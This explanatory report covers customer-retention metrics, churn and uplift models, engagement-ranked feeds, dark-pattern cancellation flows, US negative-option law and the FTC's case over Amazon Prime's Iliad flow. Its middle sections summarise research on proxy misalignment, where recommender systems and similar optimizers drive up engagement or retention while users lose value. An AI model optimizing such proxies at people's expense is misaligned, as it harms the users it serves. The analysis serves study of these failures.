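# Systems that optimize customer retention and engagement: the record of harm from a proxy metric

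## How companies measure and manage retention

Customer retention is the share of a company's customers who stay with it over a given period. Phone operators, banks, streaming services, games and social networks track it, along with how often people return and how long they spend, and many use software to raise these numbers. The numbers serve as proxies for whether customers are better off for staying and whether the business will last, which are harder to measure. Retention and these outcomes often improve together, since people tend to keep paying for what they like. But court files, internal company documents and experiments record cases in which the numbers rose while customers lost money, time or control over their choices. Interpreting that evidence requires distinguishing the decisions made by software from those made by people.

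### Churn, retention and engagement

Churn is the share of customers who leave in a given period, and retention is the share who stay. If 1,000 people are subscribed on the first of the month and 50 of them have left by the last day, monthly churn is 5% and retention is 95%. For a single customer, *In Pursuit of Enhanced Customer Retention Management* (Ascarza, Neslin and colleagues, 2017) defines retention as "continuing to transact with the firm" and counts unpaid use, such as opening a free email account, as a transaction.

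A company that has contracts with its customers can see when they leave. A shop or a free app gets no notice, so it needs a rule for judging when a customer may have left. Ascarza and colleagues suggest dividing the time since the last purchase by the customer's usual gap between purchases, and treating anything above 1 as a warning. After six months without a purchase, someone who usually buys once a year scores 0.5, while someone who usually buys monthly scores 6. Even with a contract, a subscriber may stop using a service long before cancelling it, and until then the billing records show a retained customer.

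A small fall in churn can greatly increase the revenue a company expects from each customer. If every customer has the same chance c of leaving each month, the chance of still being a customer after k months is (1 − c)^k, and adding that up over all months gives an expected lifetime of 1/c months. Cutting churn from 5% to 4% therefore extends the average customer's stay from 20 months to 25. For a service that costs $10 a month, that raises expected revenue per new customer from $200 to $250. A one-point cut adds more time when churn is already low; going from 2% to 1% adds 50 months. Ascarza and colleagues cite an estimate, averaged over several firms, that a 1% increase in the retention rate raises customer equity (the combined lifetime value of a firm's customers) by nearly 5%.

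Real customers differ, though, in how likely they are to stay, which makes the overall retention rate easy to misread. Suppose a company has 500 loyal customers, of whom 70% stay each year, and 500 less loyal ones, of whom 20% stay. Overall retention rises from 45% in the first year to about 70% in the fifth because the less loyal customers leave sooner, even though nobody has become more loyal. A rising retention rate is therefore weak evidence on its own that the company did anything to improve it.

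Engagement is measured use of a product, such as visits, clicks, time spent, and replies. Six-month retention takes six months to observe, but engagement shows up within days, so companies use it as a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that they optimize in place of the thing they want. In the industry's usage, the thing they want is another business number. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) contrasts proxies such as engagement with a "north star" such as user retention. This involves two substitutions, engagement for retention and retention for customer benefit. The statistical methods described below check only the first.

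Companies act on these numbers using models that predict who will leave, experiments that help managers pick a version of the product, and systems that choose what each user sees.

### Models that predict who will leave

Companies build churn models from the records of past customers. *A Rolling-Window Framework for Churn Prediction and Behavioral Driver Identification* (2026) lists the usual inputs as past behaviour, transactions and usage signals, and summarizes them over a fixed observation window. Analysts fit a statistical model that relates these inputs to which customers later left, then use it to estimate each current customer's probability of leaving. Staff rank customers by this probability, choose a cutoff, and contact everyone above it with a message, a discount or a phone call.

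Companies usually also consider how much money is at stake when they rank customers. *Beyond Churn* (2026), a paper on clients who move their money out of a bank, multiplies the predicted probability that a client will do so by the predicted amount. A client with a 60% chance of moving a large balance can therefore rank above one with a 95% chance of moving a small balance.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Customer Churn Prediction in Telecommunications* (2026) works through an example with 7,043 phone subscribers. The operator contacts the fifth with the highest churn scores, 1,408 people, of whom about 937 are going to leave. If a quarter of those 937 accept an offer, and each is worth $850 over the next year, the campaign preserves about $199,000. Both the quarter and the $850 are assumptions, and the total leaves out the cost of making offers to the other 471 people, who were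 not going to leave. The example is also favorable because roughly 27% of these subscribers churn, compared with only about 2% in a prediction tournament described by Ascarza and colleagues. In that tournament, customers in the riskiest tenth were twice as likely to leave as the average customer, but about 96% of them were still staying.

There is a deeper difficulty. A high score marks a customer as likely to leave, and carries no information about whether an offer would change that person's mind. *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026), a study of mobile operators, warns that patterns of churn do not by themselves establish that any intervention would prevent it. An uplift model estimates the missing quantity, the change in a customer's probability of staying that an action causes:

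τ(x) = E[Y(1) | X = x] − E[Y(0) | X = x]

Here Y is 1 if the customer stays and 0 if not, Y(1) and Y(0) are the outcomes with and without the message, and x is what the company knows about the customer. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one person, so analysts normally fit the model to data from a randomized experiment.

*Segment Discovery* (Li, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline from the researchers' work at Amazon in which customers' risk of leaving was a poor guide to how they would respond to a message. A company counted a customer as churned after a month without a payment. Its model gave everyone a retention score, and those below 0.391 got a message promoting more services. The researchers then sent the message to a random group and compared customers with similar scores who had and had not received it. The message made almost no difference to customers scoring above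 0.6 and tended to reduce retention among the low scorers it was meant for. An uplift model that selected 6.5% of customers did better than the cutoff, with an estimated 2.35% relative gain in the retention rate, though a second estimator put the gain at only 0.65%. Both sets of estimates also imply that the cutoff policy kept slightly more customers than sending nothing, so the harm to low scorers is less certain than the finding that risk was a poor guide to response.

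After the campaign, the company uses the customers' behaviour as data for the next round of the model. Ascarza and colleagues recommend leaving a randomly chosen control group out of each campaign, since a company without one will take credit for customers who would have stayed anyway. People still decide what the offer is, how it is worded and where the cutoff falls, and the churn model is used only to select who receives it.

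### Experiments from which managers choose

An A/B test shows different versions of a product to random groups of users and compares a metric based on their actions during the test. A decision rule uses the metric to pick the winning version, which is released to everyone and becomes the baseline for the next test. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with people from 15 online platforms, reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year. A typical experiment lasts from three days to three months.

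A typical test is too short to measure the outcomes these companies care about most, and retention moves very little in any one test. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a fall in monthly churn from 5% to 4.9% takes about 760,000 users in each group and at least a month. That difficulty makes proxies appealing. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025) describes how Netflix and similar firms use them. The simplest rule is to launch the version with the largest effect on the north star. Under a proxy rule, the firm launches the version that does best on a more sensitive measure, such as engagement. Many firms add a guardrail metric, such as app crashes or calls to customer service, which must not get worse if a change is to launch. Some also keep a random group, called a holdout, on the old version for a long time to reveal slow effects.

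A proxy can mislead even when it tracks the north star metric closely. Heavy users of a service are more likely to stay, but a change that increases use may not make anyone stay longer. Chou and colleagues therefore evaluate a rule for choosing test winners by estimating how much the north star would have gained if that rule had decided a long series of past tests. They use some of each test's users to pick the winner and the rest to measure its gain, because using the same users for both would inflate the estimate when a variant won by luck. Over 123 past Netflix tests, a new rule would have raised the cumulative gain by an estimated 33%, and the company adopted it.

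This process doesn't require a learned model. Managers or designers come up with the versions, and managers decide, with the test result as one input among several. The process can still produce a design that harms customers in a way nobody planned, if the harm raises the metric and no guardrail covers it.

### Systems that choose what each user sees

A social feed has no single winning version, because the system selects posts for one user at one moment. A learned model uses that user's history to predict separately how likely they are to like, reply to or share each candidate post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results for each post and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* explains that Twitter was the first major platform to publish such a formula.

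The weights can change which post ranks first. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it. For post B, the chances are 4% and 5%. If a like and a reply both count 1, post A scores higher, 0.11 to 0.09. If a reply counts 10 instead, post B scores higher, 0.54 to 0.20. The company's staff influence what each user sees by setting these weights, without choosing individual posts.

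X, formerly Twitter, released newer code in January 2026. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), the new code removes hand-built features and ranks everything by predicted engagement. The documentation in xAI's *x-algorithm* describes a single model, based on the company's Grok language model, that ranks posts from accounts the user follows together with posts from the rest of the platform. What the user does with the feed is then added to the history that the model uses for its next predictions, and this feedback loop runs far faster than a retention campaign.

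Companies use A/B tests to choose between versions of such systems. The standard problem in Sigerson and colleagues' paper is a change to a ranking algorithm, where the company has seven days of data on clicks, likes and return visits and wants to know how the change will affect the number of daily users six months later. They add that chatbots may pose a similar problem when a company tests a change to the language model or its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives). A chatbot composes its output instead of selecting existing posts, but in a similar way, managers choose between versions and the chosen version determines what each person reads. So when a document shows that a feed or chatbot increased engagement, it takes further examination to tell whether the learned model, the managers' choice of metric, or both were responsible.

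### Cancellation flows, saves and dark patterns

A customer who asks to cancel a subscription enters a cancellation flow, the series of screens or calls they must complete before the subscription ends. Typically, the first page lists the benefits the customer will lose, the second offers a pause, a discount or a cheaper plan, and the last has the button that ends the subscription. The company counts a customer who starts the flow and does not finish it as a "save". This count includes both customers who gladly accepted a half-price membership and customers who closed the second page believing they had already cancelled.

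Plenty of retention work is unobjectionable. Ascarza and colleagues give the example of a phone operator that calls a customer who keeps paying for exceeding a data allowance and suggests a more economical plan. A game company can add levels. Such improvements also reach customers who never thought of leaving, and Ascarza and colleagues suspect that they last better than price cuts, which competitors can easily copy. Customers may also welcome a discount when they try to leave, although they learn that threatening to leave gets them one. A reasonable test of whether a retention practice is legitimate is whether customers would still stay if they knew the terms and could leave easily.

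Dark patterns, which are interface designs that lead people to choices they would not otherwise make, fail that test. Four types recur in subscriptions.

| Pattern | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Obstruction | Adds steps, delay or effort to the choice that costs the company money | Sign-up takes one click, cancellation a phone call in office hours |
| Misdirection | Uses layout, colour or wording to draw attention away from an option | A bright button keeps the subscription; small grey text ends it |
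| Confirmshaming | Words the refusal so that choosing it feels foolish or shameful | "No thanks, I like paying full price" |
| Forced action | Makes an unrelated task the condition for going on | The cancel button appears only after a survey |

The boundary between a minor delay and obstruction is blurry, though one page with an offer is only a minor delay and a series of five is obstruction. Stephanie Nguyen, then chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, pointed out in her 2024 speech *The Rebound Effect* that A/B testing and learning algorithms let companies refine such patterns faster. She was giving her own views, not the agency's. A test that compares cancellation pages by their saves will favour the obstructive page whenever it produces more saves.

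### Negative options and ROSCA

Making cancellation difficult is most profitable when customers are charged unless they act. A negative option is a contract term under which the seller treats the customer's silence, or failure to cancel, as consent to further charges. Free trials that turn into paid plans are one example. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the Western District of Washington held that memberships that renew automatically are another, rejecting the argument that a member accepts only once, by clicking to join.

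The main federal statute on online negative options is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), which became law on December 29, 2010. Under the text in the US Code (2010), a seller may not charge a consumer through an online negative option unless it does the following:

1. It discloses all material terms of the transaction, clearly and conspicuously, before it obtains the consumer's billing information.
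2. It obtains the consumer's "express informed consent" before it charges the card or account.
3. It provides "simple mechanisms" for the consumer to stop recurring charges.

Under the first duty, a company must show the terms before the customer enters a card number. Showing them later is too late, even if the customer reads them before paying. The third duty is looser. It sets no limit on pages, clicks or minutes, so companies can dispute how long a cancellation flow can be and still count as simple. All three duties apply only to charges, so they don't cover a free social feed, even one designed to keep people scrolling.

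## Why a retention metric can rise while customers lose

A manager who picks the cancellation page that keeps the most customers may trap them without meaning to. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) traces the problem to the economist Charles Goodhart, who warned in 1975 that a statistical pattern is likely to break down when someone uses it to control events. A shorter version, now known as Goodhart's law, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Retention is informative while nobody acts on it, but a company that tries to raise it can do so without making customers happier.

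### Four ways the link breaks

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms. The mildest, regressional Goodhart, is unavoidable. If a proxy equals the goal plus noise, selecting for high values of the proxy also selects for noise. A streaming service that uses retention to identify its most loyal customers will find people who love the service along with people who have forgotten they pay for it. The group is probably more satisfied than average, but less than its retention suggests. The noise makes gains smaller than they look but doesn't reverse them.

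Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes customers' behavior outside the range in which the company learned what its metric meant. Among people who open an app one to ten times a week, more visits may well mean more satisfaction. That relationship may not hold for someone who opens it ninety times a day, and a system that keeps pushing for visits will produce more such users.

In causal Goodhart, the company raises the metric without furthering the goal. Dissatisfied customers normally cancel, which lowers retention, but a company can prevent some cancellations by hiding the cancel button. Retention then rises while satisfaction stays the same or falls. The company can also change the number itself, for instance by counting paused accounts as retained.

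Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. A company that pays call-centre staff for each "save", a customer persuaded not to cancel, gives them a reason to log a dropped call as a save. Manheim and Garrabrant call failures caused by incentives "cobra effects", after a possibly untrue story that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding the snakes. Discounts that teach customers to threaten to leave are another example of a cobra effect.

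Under these definitions, whether a metric works depends on the goal of whoever chose it. If managers wanted satisfied customers and got trapped ones, they made a mistake that better measurement might fix. If they wanted revenue, the metric worked, and the customers' loss comes from a conflict of interest that better measurement won't resolve. The same test result is consistent with both cases, so theory can explain how harm arises without bad intent but can't show that there was none.

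How much damage a flawed proxy does depends on how its error behaves. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, write the metric M as the goal G plus a discrepancy ξ. If G and ξ follow a joint bell curve centred on zero, then among cases where M exceeds a high threshold m, the average goal is roughly

E[G | M > m] ≈ m × (Var(G) + Cov(G, ξ)) / Var(M)

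When the goal varies more than the discrepancy, this fraction is positive and optimizing for the metric still helps, even though the correlation between metric and goal shrinks towards zero among the selected cases. Majka and El-Mhamdi call that outcome benign. A weakening correlation alone is therefore poor evidence of harm.

The fraction can be negative if the discrepancy varies more than the goal and has a strong negative correlation with it. For example, if the goal has a variance of 1, the discrepancy has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5, the fraction is −0.25. Obstructive cancellation flows plausibly fit this pattern, because they mainly retain people who get too little from the service to want it. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which extreme discrepancies are much more common than extreme values of the goal and tend to occur when the goal is low. In that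 case, the goal falls to its minimum as the metric rises.

### When the metric leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a proxy that omits part of what people value. A person cares about L attributes of the world and gives an optimizer a proxy that covers only J of them. More of any attribute is better, but a resource constraint prevents all of them from rising indefinitely. The optimizer improves the proxy step by step and eventually gets as close to its maximum as the constraint allows.

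They prove that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because any amount left could still be given up to raise the proxy a little. This need not be disastrous, but under two further conditions, every incomplete proxy eventually drives the person's utility below any given level. The first condition is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable. Mathematically, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be compact (closed and bounded) for every u. Diminishing returns to each attribute, with some technical conditions, guarantee this. The second condition is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

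"Consequences of Misaligned AI" (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) gives the example of a content recommender with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. Suppose, with invented figures, that those two start at 1, the other two start at 7, and none can fall below 0. Utility then starts at 16 and the proxy at 2. As the optimizer shifts resources evenly towards the first pair, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5 and the proxy is at 10. The proxy can still increase, so the optimizer continues until revenue and engagement quality reach about 7.1 and the other two reach 0. The proxy and utility are then both about 14.1, which is the highest possible value for the proxy but lower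 than where utility started.

A subscription business meets some of these assumptions better than others. Its proxy is incomplete, since a count of customers kept from canceling leaves out unwanted charges, hours on the phone and trust in the company. The trade-off is also real, because customers lose whatever they pay unwillingly. But it may not begin until the company has run out of changes that help both sides, and many companies haven't. No company optimizes endlessly, though a platform that runs 10,000 tests a year comes closer than a firm that redesigns one page every two years. The assumption of unlimited loss fits worst, since a $15 subscription costs someone $15 a month until they notice, whereas a gambler can lose far more.

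In the same model, an incomplete proxy can still help under some conditions. If the optimizer must hold the omitted attributes fixed, any gain in a suitably built proxy is a real gain. Guardrail metrics do this only partially, because they cover only the harms someone thought to measure. Alternatively, people can keep revising the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small steps increase utility if the proxy covers the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resources and the optimizer wastes no resources. In the recommender example, revenue and engagement quality are the right attributes to include at first, but not after all four attributes reach 5. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) derives a related result called Goldilocks' law: even with limited information about the true objective, some proxy gives better results than today's if the optimizer's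 capabilities are sufficiently constrained.

Measuring everything customers care about may not be enough to protect them. Neth objected in 2026 that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model covers only proxies that ignore some attributes completely. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) respond with a model of proxies that depend on every attribute, and they find conditions under which disastrous ones still exist. One of their simpler examples is a railway junction with four possible settings. A proxy scores three of them correctly but gives its top score to the fourth, in which the trains crash, so a powerful optimizer picks that one. The paper proves that such proxies can exist but doesn't show that typical ones are this bad. Its results suggest why a metric that ranks ninety-nine cancellation pages correctly may still fail if an extensive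 search finds a hundredth that it ranks wrongly.

### What people do and what they want

Metrics built from behaviour can also mislead because people often do things they later regret. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has finished the potato chips and refills the bowl. The guest may have been hoping the host would take it away. The paper models a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, so the result does not depend on a profit motive.

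A user in this model views items one after another. The reflective self, which Kleinberg and his co-authors call "system 2", gets an average value v̄ from each item while it remains interested, and gives up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, interest survives with probability q. The impulsive self, "system 1", does no weighing. With probability p an item appeals to it, and the user goes straight to the next one. A visit therefore has a stage the user wants, lasting 1/(1 − q) items on average, and then a stage that only impulse sustains, lasting p/(1 − p) items. Expected session length T and net value S to the reflective self are

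T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self decides whether to visit, and stays away if S would be negative. The platform observes T but not S. The values below use v̄ = 3 and W = 1.

| Content | p | q | Items per session (T) | Net value to user (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.50 | 2 | 4 |
| Interest lasts longer | 0 | 0.67 | 3 | 6 |
| Harder to stop | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3 | 3 |
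| Much harder to stop | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 0 |
| Harder still | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

Content that holds the user's interest and content that is merely hard to stop both lengthen the session from 2 items to 3. The first raises the user's net value to 6 and the second cuts it to 3, but a platform that measures only session length cannot tell them apart. If the platform can change only how hard the content is to stop, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness (p), the value of p that maximizes engagement leaves the user with exactly zero net value. Engagement rises steadily up to that point, and any further increase in p makes the user quit abruptly. If more moreish content is also somewhat more valuable, the user's net value rises and then falls as p increases, but it is still zero when engagement is at its maximum.

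Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the content that maximizes engagement differs from the content that is best for the user, it must be either harder to stop consuming or both slower to satisfy and less valuable per item. An example of slower, less valuable content is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do.

The model fits feeds better than cancellation flows, because users in the model can leave for good whenever the platform stops being worth visiting. Cancelling a subscription takes effort, which weakens that protection. If k measures the burden of that effort, a reasonable extension of the model is that the customer stays until S falls below −k. A company that makes cancelling harder can then keep people for whom the service is worse than nothing.

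### Steering the algorithm, and improving its predictions

Users might correct the problem themselves by refusing what they don't want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models this as a game. A user's reflective self chooses whether to engage with each recommendation, their impulsive self determines for how long, and the algorithm responds by recommending whatever maximizes engagement. Refusing tempting content gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. When other users' habits have strongly biased the algorithm towards the tempting item, a user refuses it only if they look ahead more than r_b/(r_b − r_a) interactions, where r_b is the reward from the better item and r_a the reward from the tempting one. With rewards of 10 and 8, the threshold is 5 interactions. Users who don't look far enough ahead engage with the tempting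 item, which serves the algorithm's objective.

A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, lowers the threshold. If the tempting item holds attention twice as long as the better one and the click's effort is set to 1, Shirali's formula gives 3.5 interactions instead of 5. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) find in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* that organized users can improve recommendations by deliberately engaging with content they think a platform suppresses, but this protest also raises the platform's engagement.

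Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that better prediction, which companies often treat as the remedy, "may accelerate" misalignment when the objective is wrong. Quick, emotional reactions are frequent and consistent, which makes them easier to predict than considered judgements. A system that learns from behaviour therefore gets good at provoking such reactions, which become its next training data. More data of the same kind doesn't correct the misalignment. Lerman's argument is conceptual, with no theorem, and Kleinberg and colleagues' model suggests a limit to it, since better prediction could equally help a platform find content that holds people's interest for longer. The argument is strongest where appealing to impulse is the easiest way to raise the metric.

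A related mistake is to reward a step toward a goal as if it were the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case in which the best policy is to stay in an intermediate state forever if that state earns even a small reward, because reaching the real goal is followed by a long wait before the next reward. A team faces a similar temptation when it earns its bonus by persuading customers not to cancel, but the company wanted satisfied customers.

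### A worked example

In this invented example, a company randomly assigns 20,000 people who try to cancel to a short cancellation flow or a long one, 10,000 to each. 8,000 people cancel through the short flow and 6,500 through the long one, so the long flow retains 1,500 more customers. Of these extra customers, 300 accept a discount they value. The other 1,200 give up or wrongly think they have cancelled, then pay $15 a month for four months. They lose $60 each, or $72,000 in total.

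Saves rise from 2,000 to 3,500, and the test is statistically sound. The long flow raises a customer's chance of staying by 15 percentage points, so a correctly fitted uplift model would also select it.

To compare use after 30 days, suppose 1,600 of the 2,000 people who would stay under either flow are still using the service, along with all 300 who took the discount and 100 of the 1,200. For the regret survey, suppose that everyone answers, that 200 of those 2,000 regret staying whichever flow they saw, and that 500 of the 1,200 don't yet know they are still paying.

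| Measure | Short flow | Long flow |
|---|---|---|
| Saves | 2,000 | 3,500 |
| People using the service after 30 days | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Share of saved customers using it | 80% | 57% |
| People paying without using it | 400 | 1,500 |
| People reporting regret after 30 days | 200 | 900 |
| People reporting regret after four months, once all know | 200 | 1,400 |

The long flow would pass a check on total use, since 400 more people use the service. The share of saved customers who use it falls sharply, but the customers saved by each flow are no longer random groups, so their shares can't be compared fairly. Counting the people who pay without using the service, as a share of everyone who entered each flow, keeps the comparison random and shows that this group is larger under the long flow.

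The regret survey detects the harm most directly, if the company asks the right people at the right time. A survey inside the app would reach only 100 of the 1,200. Even a well-timed survey has limits, because people may not have settled answers. *Compass* (2026), a paper on social media feeds, distinguishes preferences that users can state on demand from reflective ones that emerge as they keep considering their goals. Someone who has just discovered $60 of unwanted charges will find it easier to answer than someone asked whether they regret an evening of videos.

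The long flow leaves customers as a group worse off unless the 300 who took the discount gained at least $240 each. The company could instead have offered them the same discount on one page of the short flow. That would probably have produced about 2,300 saves and few of the losses, but a company that chooses by the number of saves would still pick the long flow, which produced 3,500.

### When retention does track satisfaction

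Twelve-month retention would count at most the 300 customers who wanted to stay, because the 1,200 unwilling customers are gone after four months. The long cancellation flow may also lose the company money. At 5% monthly churn, a new subscriber paying $15 a month brings in $300 on average. If the 1,200 warn their friends and post reviews, and this deters 240 people from joining, the company loses the whole $72,000. One lost sign-up for every five angry customers seems plausible, and this estimate leaves out refunds, disputed charges, former customers who never return, and any customers lost to a competitor that advertises easy cancellation.

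Research using company data also supports this view. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, holds that increased retention "should reflect greater consumer welfare", but makes no precise welfare claims because different mechanisms could explain people's choices. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that the strongest near-term proxies for long-term user value include deeper engagement and avoiding low-quality interactions, which its system penalizes. That evidence is weaker on welfare than on business because user value is inferred from behaviour.

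Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximizing engagement is nearly optimal for users when no content is very moreish and all of it has similar value. If the best content for the user is the table's starting point, moreishness is at most 0.05, and average values are within 0.1 of 3, the user loses at most about 0.56 of a possible 4. They add that a company can learn more by measuring both how many people return and how long they stay. If sessions get longer while fewer people return, this suggests that the content is hard to stop consuming but not worth starting. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024), which separates enrichment from temptation in a similar model, concludes that platforms also need information about users' experience elsewhere, which their own consumption records cannot supply.

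Return visits to a free app are informative because coming back takes some decision, even if staying doesn't. With a subscription that renews automatically, the customer stays by doing nothing. Retention is then a good guide to satisfaction only if customers know they are paying, can cancel easily and have somewhere better to go, and the company tracks them long enough to see the unwilling ones leave. Competition and reputation can deter abuse if prospective customers hear about it before they join and the lost sales affect the people who choose the metric. An ordinary A/B test doesn't measure those lost sales, because people who decided not to sign up were never in either group.

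## Amazon Prime: what the court documents show

The FTC's lawsuit over Amazon Prime produced the fullest public record of a company weighing subscriber numbers against what its customers intended. Prime is a membership that includes fast free delivery, video and music, and it cost $14.99 a month or $139 a year when the agency sued in 2023. The FTC accused Amazon of enrolling millions of people without their consent and obstructing those who tried to leave. Amazon disputed both accusations, and the two sides settled in September 2025 before a jury reached a verdict.

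Much of the evidence remains untested. The FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023) contains allegations, supported by internal documents that the agency's lawyers selected, and the public version blacks out most of the figures. The *Order* (2025) from the US District Court for the Western District of Washington draws on evidence from both sides. It is a summary judgment ruling, so Judge John Chun could decide a point without a trial only if no reasonable jury could decide it differently. He decided several points that way and left the others to a jury.

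### How shoppers joined

Amazon offered Prime to shoppers during checkout. The court described one page with an orange button reading "Get FREE Same-Day Delivery". The only way past that page without joining was a link reading "No thanks, I do not want FREE delivery". Clicking the button enrolled the shopper in Prime, even if they never completed the purchase. Amazon then charged for the membership, immediately or after a free trial, using payment details it already had.

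The FTC alleged that some shoppers thought they were only choosing a delivery option, and that the monthly price and automatic renewal appeared in small print at the bottom. It cited Amazon's own surveys from late 2018 and early 2019, in which some customers who cancelled (the share is blacked out) said they had never meant to join. These surveys can't show how common the problem was among all members, because they leave out people who were happy to stay and those who hadn't noticed the charges.

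### The Iliad cancellation flow

Amazon employees called the online cancellation process Iliad. According to the FTC, Amazon launched it in 2016 and didn't substantially change it in the United States until about April 2023. Joining took one or two clicks, but the agency alleged that cancelling on a computer took at least six:

1. "Prime Membership", the eleventh link in the third column of the account menu, opened a page called Prime Central.
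2. "Manage Membership" opened a short menu.
3. "End Membership" did not end the membership. It opened a page that reviewed the services the member had used and linked to deals, videos and music.
4. "Continue to Cancel" opened a page of other payment plans and discounts.
5. A second "Continue to Cancel" opened a page with five buttons.
6. "End Now", the last of the five, cancelled the membership.

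The FTC counted four pages and fifteen options in the cancellation process, and at least eight pages and eight clicks on a phone. The court counted three pages because it left out the Prime Central page. Members who clicked links to benefits or buttons such as "Remind Me Later" left the process without cancelling.

The FTC stressed that only one of the five final buttons cancelled immediately, but two others also prevented further charges. "End on [date]" ended the membership instead of renewing it, and "Pause on [date]" put it on hold without charge until the member resumed it. The second page also offered a switch from monthly to annual payments, which would save a member about $41 over a year. Some people who left the flow there may have been glad to see that offer.

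The button labels are harder to defend. The court recorded that the button on Iliad's first page at times read "Cancel My Benefits", "Cancel My Membership" or "End My Benefits", although clicking it only opened the next page. A member who clicked "Cancel My Membership" and closed the page could easily have thought they had cancelled. The FTC alleged that employees told an executive in December 2020 that customers were making this mistake. After the European Commission raised concerns, Amazon changed the label to "Continue to Cancel" in 2021, but US customers did not get the new wording until October 2022.

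According to an internal Amazon document quoted by the court, the project's goal was to "improve [Amazon's] ability to retain members who attempt to cancel their membership". The FTC alleged that Amazon measured Iliad's success by the number of cancellations it prevented.

The court cited data showing that many people who entered Iliad without cancelling used no Prime benefits for the next 90 days. It also cited evidence that people who failed to cancel had not clicked a button to keep their membership, and might, for example, have gone to another web page. Not using Prime for three months doesn't prove that someone wanted to leave, but it would be hard to explain if most of these people had changed their minds after being reminded of the benefits.

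Business Insider reported in March 2022, citing leaked internal documents, that Prime cancellations had fallen 14% at one point in 2017, after Iliad launched. The figure is often repeated as the amount by which Iliad cut cancellations. The FTC's complaint mentions the leak but not the figure, and the court's order doesn't include the figure either. The reported fall has no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many cancellations Iliad prevented or how many of the people who stayed wanted to.

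Amazon submitted studies showing that consumers could readily find, understand and complete Iliad. It also pointed to four other ways to cancel: phone, online chat, email and a help page. The FTC answered with evidence that customers very rarely used them. The court considered this evidence relevant because a method customers don't know about may not be simple, as the law requires.

### Four attempts to make sign-up clearer

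The FTC alleged that Amazon's designers and researchers had known since at least 2016 that the checkout pages caused unintended sign-ups. They got permission to try clearer designs in 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2021. According to the FTC, which relied on internal emails and memos, executives didn't object to clearer designs as long as subscriptions didn't fall, but subscriptions fell each time Amazon made sign-up clearer.

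The part of the company responsible for Prime ran the 2018 attempt, Project Lucent. Its researchers found that the sign-up button didn't make clear that customers were joining Prime, that customers missed the option to decline, and that the price and automatic renewal weren't prominent. They tested three changes on a small group of US customers. The button "Get FREE two-day shipping" became "Start your 30-day FREE trial", the link for declining became "No Thanks", and the price and renewal terms moved out of the small print.

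The results are blacked out, but the FTC alleged that the changes reduced subscriptions. Executives met on September 24, 2018 to discuss how many sign-ups Amazon was "willing to lose in order to prevent unintended Prime Signup". According to the complaint, they acknowledged that the sign-up process lacked transparency. The Prime organization then ended the project.

In 2019, the Shopping Design organization, a separate group that studied customer complaints, took the dispute to Russell Grandinetti, a senior vice president. The FTC alleged that at a meeting on June 17, he and Neil Lindsay, the executive then in charge of Prime, read a memo that listed "customers sign up without knowing they did" as a problem. Lindsay raised the idea of making Prime as easy to decline as to join, which he called "scary". Grandinetti allegedly told the Prime organization to improve the process, but only "while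 not hurting signups".

The extent of Grandinetti's authority is disputed. The FTC alleged that he oversaw both organizations. The court cited evidence that employees felt they had to follow his guidance on Prime after a meeting about sign-up frustrations, which the court dated to March 2019. It also cited evidence that the Prime organization didn't report directly to him until 2021.

The 2020 attempt went furthest. In a memo that the FTC quoted, Prime employees wrote that Amazon had "accumulated a significant clarity debt" and asked whether its leaders would accept an initial loss of members to fix it. One employee wrote to Jamil Ghani, the vice president responsible for Prime, "An unknown $12.99 charge could mean grocery money for a family". Ghani approved a draft of the plan in June, and Lindsay agreed in July, at least initially.

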